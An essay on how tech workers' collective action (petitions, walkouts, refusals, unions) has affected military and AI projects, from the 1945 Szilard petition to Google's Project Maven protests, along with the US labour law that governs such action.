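# Collective action by tech workers and its effect on AI safety

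## What tech workers can do together, and how to judge the result

Collective action by tech workers is joint action by two or more people in the technology industry to change the conduct of their employer or of a government. Some of it concerns pay and conditions, but since 2018 engineers, researchers and contractors have also organised over what their companies build and who buys it. Much of that effort has concerned artificial intelligence. The few companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all depend on people who are hard to replace, so their staff may have some say in how cautiously AI develops. It is less clear how much say they have and whether they always use it in favour of caution.

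Collective Action in Tech, a research and organising project, keeps the main archive of these disputes. Anway used its figures in *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* to report nearly 70 workplace actions by US tech workers in 2021, up from one in 2012. The archive needs some care because its maintainers want to build a "counter-power" to the tech industry. They also find most of their cases by searching English-language news, so the archive misses disputes that were never reported, including any that staff won quietly. Its records are also concentrated in a few companies. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) calculated that 58% of the actions recorded up to 2020 took place at seven American corporations.

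### From petition to union

An internal petition is the least risky option for the employees who sign it. Only colleagues and managers can see the demand, and signers mostly risk their standing with a manager. A public letter also reaches customers, reporters and legislators. It embarrasses the company more, but signers can face discipline for discussing company business publicly. Some letters allow anonymous signatures, which lowers the risk and probably the effect too.

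In a walkout, staff stop work together, often for a few hours or a day. They may lose pay, and managers can see who left. In a sit-in, staff occupy an office or courtyard and stay after the company tells them to leave, so they risk arrest for trespass as well as dismissal.

Refusing a task takes far fewer people. In 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature that the company needed to compete for defence contracts. According to *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), Google did not want to alienate or go around such influential engineers. A small group is also more exposed, since a manager can easily identify nine people. In a research strike, which is a partial refusal, staff withhold work that would substantially improve a product but carry on with less important tasks.

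People who resign together give up their salaries and often company shares they have not fully earned. They usually threaten to resign first. The threat grows stronger with each colleague who signs, and the signatories risk losing much less if another company has offered to hire them all.

Unions sit awkwardly in any ranking by cost. Joining one may take a signature and monthly dues, while the organisers face months or years of work against an employer who often resists. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) contrasts open letters, which are fairly quick, with the "notoriously prolonged ordeal" of unionising, and reports twelve new tech-worker unions in 2021. The prize is union recognition, an employer's acceptance, voluntary or legally imposed, that a union bargains for a group of its workers. (Britain has its own statutory route to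 recognition, which comes up in the dispute at Google DeepMind.)

Workers mostly choose the easier forms of action. Boag and colleagues sorted 150 ethics-related actions from the archive, all from 2021 or earlier, and found 73 letters and petitions, 13 assemblies, 11 protest strikes and nine unions or similar bodies. These counts don't prove that letters are weak, but it matters what a letter asks for. Boag and colleagues borrow a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." A company may drop a small contract to quiet a few hundred signatories, but to give up a major product it would need to fear something worse, such as losing the staff who build it. McAlevey also treats a petition as a way to measure support. Organisers circulate one, see which departments hold back, and learn whether they could pull off a strike before they publicly threaten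 one.

### Where the leverage comes from

Leverage is the harm workers can do to an employer by leaving, stopping work, speaking out or refusing a task. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) adds a second factor, how well each side can bear its own losses during a dispute. AI researchers looked strong on both counts when Belfield wrote. Newcomers with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and a company that lost its specialists could not keep operating with a minimal staff. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power", because they were scarce.

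Belfield cautioned that the scarcity of AI talent could end. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, universities were training more, and a shift from research to routine implementation would make staff easier to replace. Not everyone who works on AI benefits from this scarcity, either. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) found that workers with recognised expertise or a strong position in the labour market were more likely to get an AI harm fixed. Workers with neither, often those whose work an algorithm directs, had to turn to courts and regulators.

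Staff also know things that outsiders don't. In at least 90% of the cases examined in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation that had done wrong. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, workers claim a say over AI on three grounds: they know the system closely, they made the product, or the system harms them. Non-disclosure agreements weaken the leverage that inside knowledge gives staff, since they can bind people even after they leave.

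Tech workers can use their public credibility to put pressure on a company through its customers and through government. When machine-learning researchers call a system dangerous, legislators and reporters have reason to listen. Belfield expected this pressure to work better on Google, which needs the public to use its services, than on Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells mainly to large clients.

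Workers can also leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. Social scientists have long asked whether leaving helps. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is going wrong, exit (leaving it) and voice (staying and trying to change it). Loyal members tend to stay and argue for longer before giving up.

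Exit and voice can help or hurt each other. A credible threat to leave makes management listen, but once the people who care most have gone, nobody is left to press the point. Hirschman thought that voice was "fatally weakened" when an organisation lost its most valuable members. A lab whose most worried researchers resign one at a time may end up with a staff that worries less. Hirschman's later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, explains that his original argument treated exit as generally costless, loyalty aside, and voice as requiring time and effort. It then describes situations in which that effort becomes a benefit. Exit is also costly for lab staff with valuable unvested shares, which may be one reason why people with excellent job prospects still sign petitions.

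### What US law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together, with or without a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces it. Section 7 of the Act covers "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". The NLRB's *Concerted Activity* gives examples that include petitioning for better hours, jointly refusing unsafe work and going together to the media about problems at work. An employer may not fire, discipline or threaten people for doing these things. Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* reprints a clear case, in which the Board found that a company had unlawfully fired workers who had protested about an unheated machine shop.

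Smith Anderson's *Concerted Activities* (2025) states that only "non-supervisor employees" have the right to act together. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, shortly after the Supreme Court had let foremen unionise, on the theory that an employer needs the undivided loyalty of the people who manage its workforce. Anyone with the authority to use independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline or responsibly direct others is a supervisor, whatever their job title. A senior researcher who runs a team at an AI lab may well qualify, so the people with the most leverage can lack this protection.

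Protests about a product have weaker legal protection than protests about pay. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that political advocacy can count as mutual aid when it serves employees' interests as employees, but said that this link can become too weak. NLRB lawyers applied that limit in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). Microsoft had fired two employees who held a protest at its headquarters in 2024 against its business with Israel. Security staff had repeatedly told them to move the protest off the property. The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition. One of its demands concerned the safety and free speech of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and their allies. The lawyers thought this connection was too indirect to show that improving working conditions was an aim of the protest, and concluded that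 the firings were lawful.

The protesters also argued that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, and in turn its profits and its employees' pay. The lawyers rejected this too. They wrote that, under existing precedent, the clause doesn't cover efforts to influence the product or the overall direction of the business, even if those efforts have some side effect on the company's finances. Most demands about AI safety are efforts of this kind.

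The limits of legal protection for workplace protest can still change. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026) compares the Microsoft case with *Home Depot* (2024), in which the Board protected an employee who would not remove "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron, because the message grew out of group complaints about racism at that workplace. The NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn that decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* points out that memos like the Microsoft one do not bind the Board. In McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, the lawyer Hugh Murray says that a board under another administration could decide differently. Redmond (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the memo for making the limits more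 predictable.

Gaskins (2026), in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, argues that employees can win protection for climate advocacy by framing climate change as a workplace issue. AI staff could similarly ask for protection from retaliation when they report a danger, or for a right to decline certain work. The framing has to be sincere, though, because a federal appeals court held in 2012 that workers cannot protect an unprotected goal by presenting it as a protected one. Even a recognised union might make little progress on moral aims, since OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech* doubts that employers have any duty to bargain over them.

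### Two meanings of safety

People who organise for "AI safety" may want one of two different things. Some want limits on use, such as bans on mass surveillance or on weapons that kill without human oversight. They worry about what a customer will do with a system that works as intended. Others want protection against loss of control, in which a powerful AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built it and nobody can stop it in time.

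Belfield treated these as separate causes. In 2015, an open letter on autonomous weapons drew 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers, and another on developing AI safely and beneficially drew more than 8,000. The remedies also differ. A company can use its contracts to limit how its technology is applied, but loss of control calls for testing, slower development, and someone with the authority to halt a project. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks who inside an organisation can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, not just recommend a stop or request a delay.

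Workers can win limits on how AI is used without making the models easier to control, or the reverse. A lab might refuse all military work and still train a model it cannot control, and an army might buy a thoroughly tested, obedient model and use it to watch a whole population. Much of the early activism was about how AI was used. Of the 25 AI-related actions between 2010 and 2020 that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied, ten opposed specific corporate contracts.

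### Five questions for every episode

Participants tend to claim success too early, and companies tend to deny that pressure influenced them, so it helps to ask the same questions about each case.

1. What did the workers demand?
2. What did the company or government do within months?
3. What remained after two years? Managers can reverse a promise once attention has moved on. For the disputes of 2026 nobody can answer this yet.
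4. Did the result run toward caution or toward speed? It ran toward caution if it restricted, delayed, opened to view or put under oversight an AI system or its use. It ran toward speed if it removed a restraint on building, releasing or selling AI, whatever the participants intended. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) allows for both outcomes, arguing that AI workers can steer development towards harm as well as away from it.
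5. What would probably have happened anyway? This includes displacement, where the refused work simply goes to another company.

The hardest question is whether the workers' action caused the result, because several causes usually act at once. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Two years later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its system. By then researchers had published evidence of racial bias in such systems, civil rights groups had campaigned against them, millions of people had protested over the police killing of George Floyd, and IBM had just left the market. The letter may have helped, but nobody can give it sole credit.

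An invented case shows how the answers fit together. A lab called Larkfield plans to release a model in March. In January, 300 of its 900 staff sign a petition asking for a three-month delay so that outside testers can check whether the model deceives its users. The petition also asks for a panel that can veto future releases. Managers agree to a two-month delay and create the panel. The model comes out in May, along with the testers' report. Two years later, the panel still meets, but the chief executive has made its decisions advisory. Then a former manager reveals that a chip shortage would have delayed the release until April anyway.

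The staff got most of what they asked for within months, but after two years only the published report and a panel without a veto remained. These changes favored caution and addressed the risk of losing control of the model, but they don't limit who may buy it. The petition accounts for only one of the two months' delay. Even that month did little good if a rival released a similar, untested model in April and took Larkfield's customers. If the 300 had instead resigned over the same fears, founded a competitor and pushed both companies into releasing sooner, their action would have favored speed over caution.

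## Scientists and engineers who refused before 2018

Scientists and engineers had tried to stop or refuse work they thought dangerous long before Google staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. Five well-documented cases between 1945 and 2016 can be used to test two ideas about timing. The first is that workers have little power once the product exists. The second is that keeping a promise not to start work is easier than winning a demand to stop it.

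### The Szilard petition, 1945

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to develop atomic power. By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered, and Szilard, who was chief physicist at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, wanted to stop the army from using the bomb on Japanese cities.

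Szilard's first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked President Truman to rule out using the bomb for the rest of the war. It drew 59 signatures, and he softened it to win more. The final version, dated 17 July, was *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed it, including Szilard. Gest, a chemist who had signed a related petition at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, later searched the archives and counted about 152 names across three petitions (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). At Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the bombs, laboratory head J. Robert Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition.

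None of the signers took part in the decision. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) traces it to the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators. On 1 June the committee advised using the bomb against Japan "as soon as possible", and historians believe Truman decided later that day. The petition therefore came more than six weeks after the decision, and one day after the first successful test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent it by a slow route to the Secretary of War's office, where an assistant put it in the secret file on 1 August. Truman never saw it. An official 1946 memo, which Gest reprints, explains that "the proper authorities" had already settled the question.

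The signers did not threaten to stop work, and a threat might not have helped. Byers writes that the Chicago laboratory had largely solved its main problems, and its staff had begun to discuss what would happen after the war. The army still needed the scientists at Los Alamos, but they were rushing to finish, and few asked whether they should continue. Years later, Richard Feynman said with regret that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

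Officials could also interpret the scientists' views as they liked. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports a poll of 150 Chicago staff in which 15% wanted the most militarily effective use of the bomb, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers. Kenneth Nichols, the colonel who forwarded the petition to Groves, later added the first two figures and wrote that 61% had favoured using the bomb against Japan. Adding the second and third figures instead gives 72% who wanted a demonstration first.

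Someone in the Manhattan Project drew up lists that sorted the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left. Gene Dannen, who published details of the lists alongside the petition, concludes that officials used them for retaliation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signers went on working in the weapons industry. Many could not get a security clearance, and others stayed away on principle.

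### The research stoppage at MIT, 1969

The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been designing guidance systems for the Navy's submarine missiles since 1957. Its latest was for Poseidon, a missile that could deliver several warheads and first flew in 1968. That November, three MIT physics students discussed over dinner how they could oppose military research. Physics Today's *Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals* (1969) describes how their conversation led to a national protest on 4 March 1969.

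The professors who joined them disliked the word "strike". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), which 50 senior faculty members signed, asked colleagues to stop research for one day of discussion. The professors also got the administration to endorse the day, and Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power* (2019) argues that it lost most of its force as a result. Groups at 40 or more campuses took part, and several thousand people came to the talks at MIT. MIT's press office announced that research was continuing at "close to normal level". The Michigan Daily reported that 80 of the 1,200 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, worked double shifts to make up for the lost research.

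Eighteen MIT professors objected to the stoppage partly because research works on a timescale of "years and decades, not days". That timescale also explains why stopping for one day did MIT so little harm.

In April the students turned to the laboratory itself and demanded a moratorium on all weapons research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused and appointed a review panel. That autumn MIT's governing body ruled out new work on weapons intended for deployment, and in May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would separate from the laboratory, by then renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. The March stoppage probably contributed only a little to this outcome. According to Bunk, the administration did not seriously consider forcing the laboratory out until students had tried to storm it later that spring.

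The missile work continued after the laboratory became independent of MIT in 1973. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), reports that all its government contracts moved with it. Managers found decisions easier without MIT, and in 1979 the Navy deployed the Trident I missile with Draper guidance. This was a clear case of displacement, which many of the students had argued against because they wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and give it peaceful work. The Navy depended on the laboratory's engineers, not on the students or their professors, and many people at the laboratory felt threatened by the review panel's investigation.

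Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, recounts how Stanford's faculty effectively banned classified research from campus in April 1969. Twenty-five staff members of one laboratory left for the Stanford Research Institute and took $800,000 in contracts with them. The university then gave up control of the institute without restricting its research.

Under MIT's new rule, existing projects such as Poseidon continued, but a faculty-led committee held up the laboratory's proposal for Trident because it might break the rule. New projects were therefore easier to block than existing ones, but only while MIT owned the laboratory.

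### Polaroid and South Africa, 1970 to 1977

In 1970 Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, a chemist and a photographer at Polaroid's headquarters in Massachusetts, saw a sample identity card for a South African government department on a noticeboard. They discovered the government was using Polaroid's instant cameras to make passbooks, the documents used to control where black South Africans could go. Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid* (2020) describes how they and a few colleagues formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. The group demanded that the company leave South Africa, denounce apartheid, and give its profits from the country to African liberation movements.

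*Actions at Polaroid* (Contreas, 1971) reports that Polaroid's managers had already been discussing the company's South African business for six years when workers objected to it. Polaroid equipment took 20% of all passbook photographs there in 1970, according to the company's own figures, reported by Harvard's student newspaper in *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*.

The decision was up to Polaroid's managers, who made some concessions within weeks. On 6 October the company denied in a memo that there was any sign the government was using the identification system to carry out apartheid. On 21 October, after a public rally, it announced in a second memo that it would end sales that might serve the passbook programme. In January 1971 it began what it called an experiment, under which it would stay in South Africa but sell nothing to the government, and its local distributor would raise black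 workers' pay. Williams had already left when Polaroid fired Hunter and another organiser, Clyde Walton, that year.

They continued the campaign from outside, with a boycott that students, churches and unions could join. In 1977 a Boston Globe reporter revealed that the distributor was still secretly supplying the government through a Johannesburg pharmacy, in unmarked boxes. Polaroid cut its ties with South Africa on 21 November. It was the first major American firm to withdraw for political reasons, according to the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*.

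In this case workers had power even though the cameras had been on sale for years and the movement "was never more than a handful of employees", as Dissent puts it. A likely reason is that the South African government kept needing new film from the company to print passbooks, whereas by July 1945 the army could do without the Chicago scientists. Polaroid also sold cameras to the public and was proud of its liberal reputation, so a boycott could hurt it.

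The campaign against Polaroid took seven years and a newspaper investigation to succeed, and even then South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986 (Mait, *Polaroid's Experiment in South Africa*). The campaign may have had a larger effect on other companies. *The World Is Watching* (2015) argues that Polaroid's experiment led American firms to question their own presence in South Africa and inspired students to press their universities to divest.

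### The Star Wars pledge, 1985 and 1986

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was President Reagan's programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. In the spring of 1985 its managers began recruiting university researchers. They received about 3,000 inquiries and advertised the response as overwhelming. Scientists who opposed SDI answered with a pledge, reprinted by the American Physical Society, "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Several thousand academics signed it.

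They acted early, while most of the programme was still research, and they understood that their leverage was their universities' prestige. The pledge warned that the programme wanted famous institutions to take part so that it could win support in Congress. As the society points out in *Interface with the Public*, anyone who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so quietly.

David Parnas, a computer scientist, had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and did not object to military work as such. In May 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative office invited him onto a panel on battle-management computing that paid $1,000 a day. He resigned from the panel on 28 June and attached eight short essays, which he published that year in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

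Parnas argued that software is harder to trust than most other engineering. If a bridge holds at two loads, an engineer can usually trust it at the loads in between, because small changes have small effects. In software, a tiny error can cause complete failure, and a program can be in so many distinct states that testers can try only a small fraction of them. Programmers therefore expect to find and repair serious faults after a system goes into use. They could not do this with a missile shield, because its designers could not know what decoys and tactics the enemy would use, nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and the battle would end before anyone could correct a fault. Parnas accepted that the software might work, but he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust it, so the United States could not safely give up its own missiles.

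Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded to The New York Times (1985) that it was "probably true" that existing programming methods would not be reliable, but said the research was meant to find better ones and that computer simulation could test them. This does not really answer the objection, because a simulation contains only the attacks its authors think of. The panel carried on without Parnas, and the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the necessary software was within reach.

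Other scientists disagreed with the pledge. *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* (Physics Today, 1986) reported that about 90 formed a group in favour of SDI. Jack Ruina doubted the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned against pressuring colleagues who wanted the grants. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists to check that the signers were not just a loud minority. Those surveyed opposed SDI by nearly two to one, according to Physics Today (1986).

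The White House and Congress decided SDI's future, and the research continued with other scientists. The government ended the programme in 1993 without having built the shield. Science for the People's *What is a Radical Analysis of Science?* mentions a 1988 article, subtitled "How Scientists Are Stopping SDI", in which activists were already claiming some credit for stopping the programme. The pledge and Parnas's testimony to Congress may have strengthened the programme's critics, but the cost, the technical problems and the end of the Cold War would be enough to explain the outcome.

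The pledge was easy to keep because most signers gave up a grant they might have won, not a salary they already had, and none needed a manager's consent. Refusals of this kind were also easy for the programme to work around, because it could offer the money to someone else.

### The Never Again pledge, 2016

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump suggested a possible registry of Muslims. After the election, Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the software company Slack, helped draft a public pledge by tech workers not to build one. It had about 60 signatures when it came out in December, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. The organisers wrote in neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here* that it had more than 2,500 within a week, and that they then stopped publishing new names.

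The signers refused to build a database of people by religion or to help with mass deportations. They also promised to argue inside their companies for collecting less data, and to resign if that was the only way to avoid complying, according to ANCA's *Tech Leaders Cite Armenian Genocide in Pledge Rejecting Registries* (2016). Their employers were slower to commit. Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry* reported that, of nine technology companies journalists had asked about helping with a registry, only Twitter had publicly refused.

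No group in these five cases acted earlier than the pledge's signers, who acted when the registry had no contract, budget or design. That makes the pledge's effect very hard to judge. The Christian Science Monitor's *True menace or 'straw man'?* asked at the time whether the registry was a real plan. But the government had previously run the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System, which critics called a Muslim registry. The pledge may have discouraged officials or companies from trying again, or perhaps nobody ever asked a signer to do the work.

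Deportation was a harder test of the pledge, because immigration agencies were already customers of tech companies. By 2020, as Dissent notes, office workers at several tech companies had protested their employers' dealings with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The pledge bound only its signers, so their companies could still take the contracts and give the work to someone else.

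## Project Maven and the contract protests of 2018 and 2019

In 2016, signers of the Never Again pledge refused in advance to do certain kinds of work, though nobody had offered it to them. Fourteen months later, staff at Google discovered that their company was already working on Project Maven, which many of them would have refused to do. Their protest became the best-known success of tech-worker activism. Staff at Microsoft and Amazon soon protested their own companies' contracts, but mostly failed.

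### A pilot project for drone video

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring commercial AI into the armed forces quickly. It started with drones, which were filming far more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case in which five people stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven used computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) reports that the first goal was to detect and label vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. The system also let the military track individuals as they came and went from different places.

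Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, badly wanted Google to work on it. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor first approached the company's AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google's cloud division, which was looking for customers, took the job. It would write the detection software, and Cukor hoped it would also build a map display similar to Google Earth for use in war.

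Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Most staff knew nothing about the project until late February 2018, when word spread on an internal mailing list. The technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's story in March. Google told them it was supplying open-source software for unclassified data. It said the system flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

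### The letter and the leaks

In a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, printed by IT-Online (2018), staff asked the company to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". They also warned that the plan would "irreparably damage Google's brand", in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project*.

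More than 3,000 people had signed the employees' letter by early April. By the start of June the total had passed 4,000, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), and Firstpost put it above 4,600. That was roughly 6% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had about 70,000 employees according to Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics, from whose departments Google needed to recruit, signed a separate letter.

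Managers tried to play down the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told a staff meeting that it was worth "only" $9 million. On 31 May, The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported a higher figure. A member of Google's defence sales team had written in a September 2017 email that Google would get $15 million over the 18 months, and that the programme's budget should grow to $250 million a year. The email also linked Maven to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a $10 billion contract to run the Pentagon's cloud computing. The Pentagon was already speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which the salesperson called "priceless".

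Greene announced the next day that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, with "no follow-on to Maven". According to Gizmodo's account of the meeting, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company.

Project Maven offers unusually direct evidence that workers caused a result. Google's sales staff had expected the work to grow, and the executive in charge blamed the backlash when the work ended. The protesting workers still got less than they asked for. Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts.

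### What the AI principles ruled out

Google responded to the second demand on 7 June with seven AI principles and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons and anything else whose principal purpose or use is to injure people or directly help someone to injure them, as well as technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Two broader exclusions covered technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

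These terms were much narrower than a ban on "warfare technology". The weapons clause depends on a system's principal purpose, so software that labels trucks in a video might be allowed, even if an officer later uses the label to choose a target. Google had always described Maven as non-offensive, and under that description the new principles could have allowed it. The surveillance clause relies on international norms that the document doesn't name. Google also promised to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

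Employees had asked in their letter for a policy that Google would enforce. The company set up internal reviews, but under the principles neither staff nor outsiders could block a contract. The weapons exclusion still easily met the two-year test, because Google kept it until February 2025.

### Who did the work afterwards

While Google was leaving Project Maven in 2018, the software reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. Google's algorithms supported operations there until the contract ended. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms, which another company maintained until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

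Google helped hand the work over to another contractor. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's ethics review had approved the new contractor. The arrangement shows that a company can keep a pledge not to build a system while still renting out the computers it runs on.

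Several companies shared the rest of the work. Microsoft and Amazon took on drone imagery, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*, and the leaked emails show that Amazon's cloud division already had some Maven work in 2017. Cukor turned to Palantir for the map display, having been impressed by its software in Afghanistan. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir took some persuading because it wanted to do the data analysis, not just a user interface. Over six months, Palantir built a pilot in competition with other firms, and the pilot became Maven Smart System, now the project's main product.

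The public learned of Palantir's role in December 2019, when The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that the company's staff called the project "Tron", after the film. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, would not confirm the report but said that if it were true, "I'd be very proud" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company's relationship with government agencies*).

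This was large-scale displacement, and it strengthened Palantir, a company with far fewer reservations about military work. Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. American forces later used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Soon afterwards, in March 2026, the Pentagon ordered that it become a formal programme with its own place in the budget.

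The protest may have delayed Maven. Kraus calls Google's exit a major setback for the project, though it had money to recover with, because a month after the story broke the Pentagon had given it another $100 million. The protest may also have led the Pentagon to be more secretive about Maven. Staff and reporters had exposed a hidden contract, but soon after the controversy the Pentagon began to exempt Maven from freedom-of-information requests. Nobody has shown that the controversy was the reason.

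### JEDI and Dragonfly at Google

Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI in October 2018, four days before bids were due. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* said that Google could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Google also said it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had been willing to split it, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

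Staff had less obvious influence on Google's withdrawal from the JEDI bidding than on Maven. Google lacked the required certifications and would have struggled to win anyway, though some newspapers treated the withdrawal as another surrender to employees. Staff may have contributed to the lack of certifications, because the nine engineers who refused to build a security feature earlier that year were holding up this kind of work. JEDI went to Microsoft in 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. Google then won a share of its replacement, which the Pentagon divided among four companies in December 2022.

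Dragonfly was Google's prototype search app for China, designed to hide results the Chinese government censored. Journalists revealed it in August 2018, and that month about 1,400 Google employees signed an internal letter asking for more openness and a role for staff in ethics reviews, but not for Google to drop the project. Several hundred employees demanded that in a public letter in November, a few weeks after thousands of Google staff had walked out over sexual harassment. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, called Dragonfly exploratory and told Congress in December that the company had no plans to launch it "right now".

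A narrower dispute seems to have done more damage to Dragonfly. Google's privacy staff complained that managers had bypassed them, and the company cut the project's engineers off from a source of Chinese search data they relied on. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly, and two years later it had not revived the project. Staff share the credit with human rights groups and Vice President Mike Pence, who had publicly told Google to stop. It also helped that Google had not launched anything, so it had no users or revenue in China to give up.

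### Microsoft and Amazon refuse

Microsoft employees first protested over immigration. In June 2018, during the public outcry over the Trump administration's separation of migrant children from their parents, people noticed an old blog post in which Microsoft boasted of its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). More than 100 employees signed a letter within hours, according to The Washington Times (2018). They wanted Microsoft to cancel its ICE contract, worth over $19 million, and to refuse clients who violated international human rights law. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, condemned the separations and played down Microsoft's part in them. Bach (2018) reported in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* that Nadella kept the contract.

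A month later, employees confronted Nadella at an event for interns with a petition of more than 300,000 names. Only about 500 belonged to Microsoft staff, according to Jezebel's *Microsoft Workers Reportedly Confront CEO With Petition Demanding Termination of ICE Contract*. Microsoft still did not change its position. In October 2019, Fortune (2019) reported a similar letter about GitHub, the code-sharing service that Microsoft had bought. Its writers stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. GitHub kept its ICE contract, even though it was worth only about $200,000.

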